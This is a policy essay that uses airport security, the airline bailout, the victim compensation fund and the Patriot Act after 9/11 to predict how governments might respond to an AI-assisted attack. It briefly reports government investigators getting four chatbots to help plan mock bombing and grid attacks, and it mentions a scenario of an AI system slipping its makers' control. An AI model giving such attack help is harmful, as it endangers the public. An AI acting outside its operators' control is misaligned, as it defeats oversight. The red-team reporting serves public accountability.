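# Airport security after 9/11 as a model for the response to an AI-assisted attack

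## What the September 2001 comparison predicts about AI

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized and crashed four airliners in the United States, killing nearly three thousand people. The government then handed passenger screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), required stronger cockpit doors, and enlarged its watchlists of people to bar from flying or check more closely first. It put no lasting limit on the size, speed or number of airliners, and air travel recovered and grew. An attack assisted by artificial intelligence (AI) might lead to a similar response, with new checks on the people who use AI systems and few limits on what the systems can do.

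### Airports before the attacks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the security rules, and the airlines and airports carried them out. Most checkpoint screeners worked for security companies under contract to an airline, according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*. Congress had told the FAA both to regulate civil aviation and to promote it, and the airlines resisted anything that cost money or slowed passengers down. The Commission's final report, in its section on the FAA, *Adaptation*, quotes a longtime FAA security official who described the airlines' attitude to security rules as "decry, deny and delay".

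On 10 September 2001, travellers walked through a metal detector, often with friends or relatives who had no ticket but came to the gate with them. Small blades were legal on board. The TSA's history lists box cutters among the things passengers could carry, but the Commission's staff found that the airlines' checkpoint guide barred them. The guide allowed "pocket utility knives" with blades under four inches and didn't explain to screeners how to tell the two apart. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives had failed because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have made queues longer.

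There were also some identity checks, but they did very little. The FAA's no-fly list held 12 names, while a State Department watchlist held about 60,000, including two of the future hijackers. A computer program selected passengers who might pose a higher risk, but the FAA had designed the response to selection to stop a bomber who checks a suitcase and doesn't board. The airline flagged all five hijackers on American Airlines Flight 77, three through the program and two because their identification was inadequate. It held the checked bags of two of the men until they had boarded and took no action on the other three, who had not checked bags.

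The last line of defence rested on an assumption about hijackers' motives. Airlines trained crews to follow the Common Strategy, which was to go along with hijackers' demands, land the aircraft and leave the rest to the police or the military. Decades of hijackings supported this approach, because the longer one lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. The same assumption made reinforced cockpit doors seem pointless. When someone proposed them in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union's security committee replied that he would open even a vault door if a hijacker had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. The government had 33 air marshals, almost all of them on international routes.

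Over twenty years, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, and the Transportation Department's inspector general had repeatedly published findings that checkpoint screening worked badly. But no one had hijacked or bombed an airliner inside the United States for a decade, and many officials took that as proof that the system worked. The Commission's staff observed that most features of aviation security were reactions to particular incidents. That pattern is the main reason to expect that rules for AI will also be written more in response to a shock than to warnings.

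### Four kinds of response

The comparison concerns misuse, meaning a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. An AI system that acts outside its operator's control is a separate danger, and the politics after such an event could be quite different. Two kinds of model matter for what a government could do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, so the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

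One of the four kinds of possible response is access control, which sets who may use a technology and what proof of identity or purpose they must give. Straight after the attacks, the FAA restricted airport gates to ticketed passengers, as Yamat (2026) recounts in *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here's how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*. The AI company Anthropic similarly limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it announced in April 2026. It first gave a private version to selected firms such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) in *The Next Mythos Moments*.

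Inspection means checking what a person carries or asks for. The aviation security law of November 2001 required every checked bag to be screened for explosives. AI companies inspect conversations. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager who had used it to discuss gun violence.

Hardening makes a target more difficult to damage. The same 2001 law required reinforced cockpit doors. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used early access to Mythos to find and patch flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them.

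A capability limit is a rule about what a technology may be able to do, or whether anyone may build or release it. Aviation has only a weak example, the order that grounded civil aircraft for a few days after the attacks. In a clearer example from AI, the Trump administration barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model in June 2026 because it feared the model's cyber capabilities, then lifted the restriction at the end of the month. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, had gone further, suggesting that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with a new medicine.

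One AI model can be subject to several of these measures at once, and the same government can switch between them within weeks. The measures differ in who or what bears the burden. Access control and inspection screen the technology's users, hardening burdens whoever owns the target, and only a capability limit constrains the technology itself.

How a government chooses among them depends partly on how it describes the problem. Political scientists use the term securitization for when leaders treat an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international-relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) describes much the same mechanism. Once people see an incident as a crisis rather than an isolated failure, more measures become legitimate,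 and a few officials or experts can bypass the usual vetoes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that those officials would come from intelligence agencies and the military, which lean towards secrecy and central control and become the easy fallback if civilian agencies have no tools ready.

### The prediction in five parts

If the aviation precedent holds, an AI-assisted attack that dominates US national politics should have the following results. Any of these predictions could turn out to be false.

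1. The response targets users more than the technology. Most of the lasting rules concern who may use powerful models and which requests providers must check. A durable legal ceiling on what models may do, or on the training of larger ones, would count against this.
2. Lawmakers adopt proposals that already exist. The main provisions of the emergency law should be traceable to bills, reports or agency drafts that predate the attack.
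3. The state protects the industry. It offers money, legal protection or public contracts to the leading developers, and does not leave them to sink under lawsuits and lost customers.
4. The rules outlast the fear. They remain in force after public worry has faded, even where the original law contained a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.
5. Use of the technology keeps growing. After a possible dip, more people use AI systems, and for more purposes, than before the attack.

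One of these parts can be true while another is false. A government could rescue the AI companies and still cap their models, or it could adopt an old proposal that happens to be a capability limit. Confirming the second part would therefore be little evidence about the first.

The second part has the widest support outside aviation. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, part of a series on AI policy by gabsherm, points to two examples. The bank rescue of 2008 grew from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents followed the SolarWinds hack of 2020 and drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the hack became public. These cases were selected, though, and Congress eventually acted in both. Estimating how often a shock turns an existing proposal into law would also require counting the crises that produced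 no law.

On the fourth part, the record since 2001 is mixed, and not every emergency measure has been permanent. Route Fifty's *How 9/11 changed the way America surveils its citizens* (2026) quotes one observer who expects the bodies that coordinate federal, state and local authorities to last: "they're going nowhere". The article also notes that Congress later curtailed some of the most sweeping surveillance powers or let them expire. It therefore seems safer to expect agencies to last than to expect every power to last.

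### Who draws the comparison, and why

Some writers invoke 2001 to warn about overreach. In a column for the 25th anniversary, Emil Guillermo (2026) moves directly from fear of terrorists to fear of AI, writing that "Temporary emergency became permanent infrastructure". Bray and Jonas, in *Democratization of Danger*, fear a "knee-jerk overswing" towards central control after an attack with drones or engineered pathogens, but their preferred precedent is dynamite. They argue that free societies in the early twentieth century responded to anarchist bombings by regulating the ingredients of explosives and improving detective work, while still allowing industry to use explosives. That history fits the first and fifth parts of the prediction about as well as airport security does. The lesson Bray and Jonas take from 2001 is that the government failed to connect information it already held.

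Others want proposals ready before an event opens what political scientists call a policy window, a short period in which it is politically possible to adopt them. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that governments could deploy quickly in a crisis. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) criticizes state bills on AI safety for covering ongoing oversight but not crisis response. LawAI wants Congress to legislate before the next surprise, citing the export controls that the US Commerce Department placed on an Anthropic model in 2026. Whether or not the controls were wise, the government had to improvise with legal powers that were not written for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

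People who prepare a response in advance still have to decide what it should contain. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists as a bad outcome a policy that strongly limits the deployment of AI models "while allowing training to continue full speed ahead". The first part of the prediction would lead to something close to that. A commenter disagreed, arguing that limits on deployment cut revenue and therefore the investment that pays for training. If the commenter is right, access controls could slow the technology without restricting its development directly, but only if they were strict enough to cost developers a good deal of business.

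The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* suggests that the response to an AI-assisted attack may not follow the airport precedent. It contrasts resilience, which is hardening across a whole society, with nonproliferation, which keeps dangerous capabilities out of most hands. It argues that governments that neglect resilience now will be forced into nonproliferation later, even though nonproliferation is more onerous and less effective. On this view, the response depends on how much hardening is in place when the attack comes, and a badly prepared government would resort to limiting capabilities.

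The other is *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, also a forum post, which explicitly compares the response to 2001 ("There'd be a TSA and a war in the wrong country") but still expects the state to cut back AI research itself. In its scenario, though, an AI laboratory causes the disaster with a system that no longer does what its makers intended. The developer is at fault, so a response aimed at users would make no sense. Misuse involves a human attacker, as in 2001, and this is the strongest reason to expect rules about people, though the public may blame the developer too.

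### AI-assisted attacks up to November 2026

People have already killed with some help from AI systems. On 10 February 2026 a teenager whose account OpenAI had closed shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had not alerted the police when it closed the account, and much of the anger afterwards was about what the company knew and did not pass on. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a second account of hers only after the shooting. Closing the first account had not kept her out, and that kind of gap invites demands for identity checks.

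Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks how extremists use technology, lists more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). One is the November 2025 explosion in Delhi. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the organisation's account that members of a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. These counts establish that attackers used AI, but not that the attacks would have failed without it.

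Inspection of requests also still lets dangerous ones through. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reported that federal investigators from the Government Accountability Office had posed as members of the public and obtained help from four leading chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) with two mock plots, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. Under an earlier name, the same office had criticised airport checkpoints for two decades before 2001.

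No attack reported by late November 2026 comes near the scale of September 2001, and none has dominated American politics as the prediction requires. The prediction is conditional on such an attack and gives no probability that one will occur. There are reasons to doubt that one will. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that terrorists tend to stick with methods they trust, since a failed innovation wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group; guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. The next large attack could well be a conventional one planned partly with a chatbot. Politicians would then have to decide whether it counted as an AI attack, and some would prefer to focus on guns, borders or the police.

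## The grounding of flights and the rescue of the airlines

The halt to flying on 11 September began with local decisions. At 9:04 a.m., about a minute after the second plane hit the World Trade Center, the FAA's Boston control centre stopped departures across New England and eastern New York State. Controllers widened the ban at 9:06 and again at 9:08. According to Kraus (2022), in *1997-2012 Update to FAA Historical Chronology*, the FAA stopped all civilian take-offs in the country at 9:25 and ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport at 9:45. More than 4,500 were then flying on instrument flight plans. By 12:15 p.m. no commercial or private flights remained over the 48 contiguous states. The FAA had never done this before, and the trade publication AIN (2007) reported that its command centre had improvised from "common sense and best available information".

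### Reopening the sky

The grounding of the airlines lasted about two days. On 12 September the government let diverted flights continue to their destinations with only their original passengers. At 11 a.m. the next day Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta reopened the airspace, but each airport could resume flights only once it met stricter security standards. PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Airspace Reopened on Case-by-Case Basis* (2001) quotes him as refusing to let the enemy win by "restricting our freedom of mobility". FlightGlobal reported that foreign airlines also had to show that they met the new standards before they could return. Mineta's conditions covered searches, check-in and parked vehicles, but not the design of the airliners.

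Restrictions lasted longer for private pilots and around likely targets. When some private flights resumed on 14 September, they had to stay at least 25 nautical miles from New York City and Washington. The FAA also barred low flying near stadiums and other large open-air gatherings. AIN reported in September that Reagan National Airport, the closest to central Washington, was closed indefinitely. It reopened on 4 October with six airlines flying to eight airports, and each passenger could take one carry-on bag and one personal item. On 26 October the airport's network grew to 26 cities.

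One order from those weeks looks more like a capability limit. On 23 September the FAA banned crop-dusting and grounded any aircraft capable of agricultural work, presumably because they can spread chemicals over a wide area. But the order affected a small industry, and airliners, the type of aircraft the hijackers had used, stayed in service.

Air traffic recovered slowly after flights were allowed to resume. On a typical weekday before the attacks, US airlines carried 1.6 million passengers on 40,000 flights. A week afterwards, only 60 per cent of commercial flights had returned, AIN reported, and the airlines were announcing permanent cuts of at least 20 per cent to their schedules. Delays at the new checkpoints also put some travellers off flying.

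Officials nevertheless went on planning for growth in air traffic. In May 2002 the FAA proposed to cut the vertical gap between aircraft flying at 29,000 to 41,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000, so that more of them could use the same airspace. A month later the General Accounting Office warned that the FAA would probably have to hire thousands of air traffic controllers over the next decade, partly to handle rising traffic. Kraus records the proposal and the warning alongside the new security rules.

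### What the airlines received

Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act (2001) on 21 September, and President Bush signed it the next day. It gave the airlines $5 billion to cover their losses from the ground stop and further losses from the attacks through the end of the year. Passenger airlines shared $4.5 billion in proportion to the seat capacity they had flown in August 2001, and cargo airlines shared the rest. An airline with a tenth of the industry's passenger capacity could therefore receive at most $450 million, and less if it couldn't document losses that large.

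The Act also authorised up to $10 billion in federal loan guarantees. A board with voting members from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Transportation Department decided on each application. It could approve a guarantee only if credit was not reasonably available elsewhere, the borrowing was prudent, and the deal was necessary to keep a safe and viable aviation system. In return, the board could take shares or warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), so that taxpayers would gain if the airline recovered. Airlines that took a guarantee had to freeze for two years the pay of anyone who had earned more than $300,000 in 2000. Neither the share option nor the pay freeze applied to the $5 billion in grants.

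Protection from lawsuits may have been worth more to some airlines than the money. The Act capped each airline's total liability for the September attacks at the limits of its insurance cover and sent all lawsuits over the crashes to one federal court in New York. Congress then set similar limits for aircraft manufacturers, airport owners and the owners of property in the World Trade Center, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Aviation security bill approved*.

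A separate clause covered future attacks. If terrorists struck an airline within the next 180 days, the Transportation Secretary could certify that the airline was a victim. This would cap the airline's liability to third parties, such as people on the ground, at $100 million, and the government would pay anything above that. The 180 days ended in March 2002. That November, Congress moved the clause into the main body of federal aviation law through its *Airline War Risk Insurance Legislation*.

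### A fund in place of lawsuits

The Act also created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which paid people injured in the attacks and the families of those killed. Anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue for damages over the crashes, except to recover payments such as insurance. Congress later let claimants sue people who had knowingly taken part in the plot. The Attorney General appointed the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg as Special Master to decide the claims. He could not consider whether an airline or anyone else had been negligent, and the courts could not review his awards.

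The Department of Justice's *Victim Compensation Fund Frequently Asked Questions* (2004) sets out the standard calculation for a death:

Award = $250,000 + $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent + lost earnings and benefits − life insurance and other compensation

To estimate lost earnings, the Fund took the victim's recent pay after tax, added employer benefits and projected the total over an average working life, with yearly growth. It then subtracted 3 per cent for the risk of unemployment and a share for the victim's own spending, and converted the result to present value. The standard method counted annual income only up to $231,000, a level that 98 per cent of earners fell below, though families could argue for more.

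The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *Claim Summaries* includes the case of a married broker, aged 34, with one dependent and base pay of $82,000. The family received $2,021,046 after the Fund deducted $466,000 for other compensation, so the loss before deductions was about $2.49 million. On the standard figures, $450,000 of that was for the death itself, the spouse and the dependent. The other $2.04 million or so was mostly lost earnings. The family of a single trader of the same age, with a higher salary of $100,000 but no dependents, received $1,356,552. In that case the formula added nothing for a spouse or children, and it assumed that single people spend more of their income on themselves.

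Many families disliked that the Fund paid different amounts for different deaths. When Feinberg submitted his final report, he conceded that equal payments might have caused less controversy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success* (2004). Some families sued over how the Fund calculated losses, but the courts ruled against them.

Even so, 97 per cent of the families of those killed joined the Fund, according to *Final Report* by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues. The Fund paid $7.049 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. The report calls the Fund "an unqualified success" and treats the participation rate as evidence. But Feinberg was judging his own programme, and the families' alternative was a slow and uncertain lawsuit against airlines whose liability Congress had just capped. The high participation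 rate therefore doesn't establish that families thought the bargain fair.

The original Fund closed in December 2003. By then, people who had worked in the rubble or lived nearby were falling ill, and Congress reopened the Fund in 2011 with a limit of $2.775 billion (Szymendera, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, 2024). In 2012 the administrator of a related health programme added more than 60 types of cancer to the list of qualifying conditions. Congress extended the Fund with more money in 2015, and in 2019 it removed the overall spending limit and allowed claims until October 2090. According to the *2023 VCF Annual report*, the Fund awarded $12.8 billion to 56,640 people from its reopening to the end of 2023. That is well above what the original Fund paid, and most of it went to people whose injuries nobody had counted when Congress created the Fund.

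### Rescue and the incentive to prevent harm

The case for rescuing the airlines is that much else depended on them. Feinberg and colleagues describe the Act's purpose as protecting the American economy from the consequences of an airline collapse. The case is strongest for losses during the ground stop, because the government's order caused them. It is weaker for the months afterwards, when the airlines were short of customers, as many businesses are after a disaster. Maintaining flights didn't necessarily require letting every airline's shareholders keep their stakes, because a bankrupt airline can often continue flying while a court sorts out its debts.

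The case against the rescue is that it could give airlines less reason to prevent the next attack. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, explains the general reasoning in the interview *Managing AI Risks* (Wolff, 2026). The threat of lawsuits pushes companies to make their technology safer, and they usually understand it better than lawmakers do. Insurers add to the pressure by requiring precautions before they provide cover, as they did with sprinklers and smoke detectors. Protection from liability can weaken both effects and create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for the damage. Protecting the airlines was especially hard to justify because they had resisted security costs for years before 2001.

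The cap on claims from September 2001 couldn't change what the airlines had already done, though it may have led other industries to expect similar treatment. The moral hazard objection applies more to the $100 million cap on future attacks, but an airline was still liable for the first $100 million, and the Secretary could deny it the cap by refusing to certify it as a victim. The government was also about to take over passenger screening, so airlines would soon have fewer precautions to skimp on. Moral hazard seems more serious in an industry that keeps control of its own safety measures.

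### Liability protection for AI developers

AI developers do keep that control. They decide how to test a model, which requests it should refuse and when to close an account. Capping their liability would therefore weaken the incentive to prevent misuse for the people best placed to do so, unless the government took over some of those decisions or set minimum standards for them.

Copying the airline liability cap would also discourage AI developers from buying insurance. In 2001 Congress tied each airline's liability to the cover it had already bought. If AI developers expected the same rule, each could reduce what it might owe after an attack by buying less cover. A law could avoid this by requiring a minimum level of cover, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

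It isn't clear that they would be. As of April 2026 most insurers had not excluded AI from their general liability policies, according to Wolff, but they had paid very few AI claims. She expects insurance to work well for self-driving cars, where frequent accidents provide plenty of data, and poorly for rare catastrophes. It can also be hard to tell how much an AI system contributed to an attack. Investigators who find malware, for example, may not know whether a model wrote it.

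The terrorism insurance market had a similar problem after 2001. In 2002, Congress created a programme that requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). After an attack, insurers pay the first part of the losses and the government pays most of the rest above a threshold, then recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on later premiums. Insurers have a reason to price the risk carefully because they bear a share of the losses, and settling the government's share in advance reduces the need for an improvised bailout.

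Every year the Treasury also asks insurers what an imaginary attack would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, and they point out that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. They accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would be hard to assess with a method designed for one attack at a time. The exercise could still give Congress a rough estimate of the losses before it had to decide who should pay.

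An AI developer might not need money as urgently as the airlines did. The ground stop cut off the airlines' income within hours, but a developer could keep serving customers after an attack unless the government ordered it to stop. If that happened, the developer could argue for compensation as the airlines did. Lawsuits are the larger threat. Anthropic has agreed to settle a copyright case brought by authors, for a sum that Wolff's interviewer put at a billion dollars, and Wolff says insurers are responsible for much of the legal cost. The Victim Compensation Fund calculated losses of almost $10 billion from deaths and injuries alone, before deductions. Claims of that size could lead even a rich developer to ask Congress to cap its liability.

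Congress might be less sympathetic to AI companies than it was to airlines in 2001. The hijackers killed airline crews and destroyed airline property, so the airlines were easy to describe as victims. An AI company whose model helped an attacker would usually have lost nothing in the attack. The businesses in danger of collapse might be the hospitals, banks or power companies that the attacker hit, and Congress could rescue them while leaving the developer to face the courts. The third part of the prediction, that the state would protect the industry, is therefore less certain for AI than the airline case suggests.

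A compensation fund would also be harder to design. Congress could limit the original Fund to people hurt at three crash sites within a few days. An engineered disease or a long failure of hospital computers could harm people across the country, and many of them would struggle to prove that the attack was the cause. Their claims would be more like those of the workers who fell ill after clearing the rubble in New York, and Congress took almost ten years to reopen the Fund for those workers.

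## The Patriot Act and other proposals that were ready before the attacks

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, the main surveillance law of that autumn, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. Much of it came from bills and requests that had been around for years, whereas Congress seems to have designed the Victim Compensation Fund from scratch in the days after the attacks.

### How a crisis turns a proposal into law

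The best-known explanation of this pattern is the political scientist John Kingdon's. His 1984 book described three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups work out solutions, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and the public mood. When a policy window opens, people who have worked for years on a proposal can attach it to the problem everyone is suddenly worried about. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, traces the idea to an older theory of organisations, which held that they contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

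Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, calls the shocks that open such windows potential focusing events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same moment as the public. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will change anything. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but don't often change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

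The September attacks fit Birkland's definition about as well as any event could. Kingdon's theory is harder to test. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers share its vocabulary but not its definitions. Researchers can also easily find a meeting of the streams once a law exists. One researcher, writing in Passenger Terminal Today, dates the convergence behind the 2001 aviation security law to 21 September, but Congress argued over the bill until November. The theory explains well why Congress was ready to act, but it is much less useful for predicting which proposals Congress will choose.

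### From the attacks to the signature

On the afternoon of 11 September, Bush told his attorney general, John Ashcroft, to make sure that such an attack couldn't happen again. Ashcroft gave the task to Viet Dinh, who ran the Justice Department's legal policy office. According to *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005), Dinh asked prosecutors and law enforcement agents around the country what powers they needed. The result was a list of fifty proposals, most of which had been made before.

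The Senate moved even faster, attaching a package of anti-terrorism measures to a budget bill on 13 September after about half an hour of debate. Senators had received the text only thirty minutes before that. Wong writes that the Senate had passed nearly half of the provisions a year and a half earlier, but in the speech Wong cites, Jon Kyl, one of the sponsors, claimed only that it had passed "some" of them.

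Ashcroft's department sent its own draft to Congress on 19 September, and he wanted a vote within the week. By then a coalition ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative Free Congress Foundation had formed against a hasty law, and more than 150 organisations endorsed its statement. At a House hearing on 24 September, all the Democrats on the Judiciary Committee and a few Republicans objected to the timetable. The chairman postponed the committee's work on the text until October.

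That added a few weeks, but the leaders of both chambers kept the final debates short. On 11 October the Senate allowed four hours for its version and took amendments from only one member, Russ Feingold. In the House, Speaker Dennis Hastert discarded the Judiciary Committee's bill and introduced the Senate's on the morning of the vote (Bendix and Quirk, *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking*, 2013). The two chambers also skipped the formal conference that usually settles their differences. The House passed the final text by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1.

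### Three surveillance powers and their history

A roving wiretap order covers whatever phones a named person uses, while an ordinary order covers a specific telephone line. Before 2001, investigators could get roving orders in criminal cases, but not in terrorism or espionage cases under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that created a special court to approve surveillance in those cases. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress to loosen the rules on roving taps. Civil-liberties groups and House Republicans who distrusted federal law enforcement objected, and Congress left the provision out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law.

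In 2001 Ashcroft argued that disposable phones had made wiretap orders for a single line useless. Liu (2011) explains in *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Set to Expire May 27* that Section 206 of the Patriot Act extended roving taps to FISA cases by relaxing how precisely an order had to identify the line or location. Section 206 was similar but not identical to the 1996 proposal, which had mainly concerned criminal investigations.

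The history of internet pen registers is a closer match. A pen register records the numbers someone dials, and a "trap and trace" device records where incoming calls come from. Because neither captures the conversation, a judge has to approve the use of either whenever a government lawyer certifies that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. The old law was written for telephone lines, and in 2000 Kyl and Senator Charles Schumer introduced a bill to extend it to the internet and make each order valid nationwide. A House committee preferred a bill that would have required investigators to present specific facts to the judge, and neither bill became law.

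Both senators backed the amendment of 13 September 2001 that revived the idea, and it became law as Section 216 of the Patriot Act. The section let investigators collect "dialing, routing, addressing, and signaling information" from any electronic communication. It excluded the contents of messages, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that contents are hard to separate from addressing information online. Unlike a phone number, which reveals little about a call, the address of a web page can reveal exactly what a person is reading. Two versions of this reform had been available since 2000, and Congress adopted the one with weaker safeguards.

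Business records fit the pattern least well. Since 1998 the FISA court had been able to order four kinds of business (transport companies, hotels, storage firms and car-rental companies) to hand over a customer's records. Investigators needed specific facts linking the customer to a foreign power or terrorist group. Section 215 covered "any tangible things" held by anyone, and investigators only had to state that they wanted them for a terrorism or espionage investigation. It looks more like a very large extension of an existing law than the revival of a rejected bill, although Wong lists access to customers' phone and internet information among the ideas left over from 1996.

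### Two commissions that reported early

Plans for new institutions also existed before the attacks. Two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, led a commission on national security that warned in 1999 of attacks on American soil. In early 2001 it proposed a National Homeland Security Agency, built around the federal disaster agency and including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. A Republican congressman, Mac Thornberry, introduced a bill based on the plan that March. The bill stalled because the agencies and the congressional committees that oversaw them would have lost authority, no disaster had made the change urgent, and in May the White House began its own review.

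Even after the attacks, Bush resisted creating a full homeland security department until June 2002. In October 2001 he had created only a small White House office. Signé describes later versions of Kingdon's framework that explain this delay better than a theory in which governments respond to a crisis by adopting the most readily available plan. These versions separate the window in which a problem gets attention from the one in which politicians bargain over a decision.

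The other commission was a response to the loss of TWA Flight 800, which exploded after take-off from New York in July 1996, killing 230 people. It became the year's top press story, according to Brookings (2016). Many people suspected a bomb, and President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission on aviation safety and security. Investigators eventually blamed a fuel-tank explosion, but by then Gore's commission had recommended explosives-detection machines for baggage, computer selection of higher-risk passengers, matching of bags to travellers, and federal certification of the companies that supplied screeners.

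The government acted on part of this list. The computer program that picked out some of the hijackers came into use in the late 1990s, and airports bought some of the machines. Airlines resisted matching every bag to a passenger on domestic flights because of the delays it would cause, and the FAA still hadn't finished its certification rule for screening companies by September 2001. After the attacks, Congress went well beyond the commission's proposals. It required explosives screening for every checked bag, and it replaced the screening companies with federal staff, which the commission hadn't proposed.

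### Testing the claim

Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, found that the policy changes after September 2001 rested largely on "preexisting ideas", with some innovation in cockpit security. The surveillance provisions and the commissions mostly support this finding. But people on both sides of the Patriot Act debate had reasons to call its contents old. Supporters could argue that Congress had already considered the ideas and needn't study them again, while opponents could argue that Congress had already rejected them. In History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a law professor recalls that many observers saw the bill as a collection of extreme proposals that lawmakers had repeatedly rejected. The two sides' agreement is some evidence that the ideas were old, but neither side had much reason to point out how far the new versions differed from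 the earlier ones.

Some measures do seem to have been new, including the Victim Compensation Fund and probably the federal programme to train and arm airline pilots. University at Albany's *Our political process will keep doing its job*, a commentary written soon after the attacks, counted arming pilots among the "more outlandish ideas" and said the administration was leaning against it, but Congress approved the programme in 2002. Reinforced cockpit doors are a less clear case, since someone had suggested them months before the attacks and the pilots' union had dismissed the idea.

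Other proposals were ready and still failed. During the 1990s the Clinton administration and the FBI wanted encryption products to include a spare key that investigators could obtain. Two days after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law along these lines, but he gave up within weeks, and the Patriot Act put no limits on encryption. A compulsory spare key would have been a capability limit, because it would have restricted how private the software could make anyone's messages. Even at the height of the fear, Congress chose to widen investigators' powers over people instead, which fits the prediction that a response will target users more than technology.

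This proposal failed while roving wiretaps succeeded partly because it would have cost more. Signé cites research suggesting that a proposal does best if it is technically feasible, fits prevailing values and has an acceptable cost. Roving wiretaps required no redesign, but a spare key would have weakened software that banks and other businesses relied on, and foreign developers could have kept selling products without one. The Justice Department also hadn't asked for a spare key.

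The time since an attack also matters. In early 2003 a Justice Department draft known as "Patriot II" leaked to the press. The Center for Public Integrity's *Draft legislation undercuts Bush domestic spying rationale* notes that the draft would have made it easier for the government to obtain lists of the phone numbers Americans dialled. The administration had a complete text and could cite the recent attacks to justify it, but never sent the package to Congress.

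The claim therefore holds in a modest form. A law written in six weeks will consist mostly of existing ideas, since there is little time to develop others. But there are always many existing ideas, and some contradict each other. Knowing which AI bills are pending helps narrow down what an emergency law might contain, but not predict which of them Congress would pass or how many safeguards would survive.

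### What the sunset clauses achieved

The Patriot Act's sunset clauses came from members of Congress who supported new powers but were wary of passing them so quickly. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee insisted on the clauses, and the committee's Democrats readily agreed. They feared that loose rules would lead to fishing expeditions and wanted Congress to review the powers in a calmer atmosphere. Although Hastert threw out the committee's bill, the final Act still set most of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

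Several important provisions were permanent. In the Act's main surveillance chapter, they included internet pen registers and "sneak and peek" warrants, which let police search a property and tell the owner later (Congressional Research Service 2004). The Act also set no expiry date for national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. Bendix and Quirk suggest that Congress overlooked the letters simply because they appeared in a different chapter, and no member mentioned them in the 2001 floor debates. An audit later found that the FBI had issued about 140,000 of them between 2003 and 2005.

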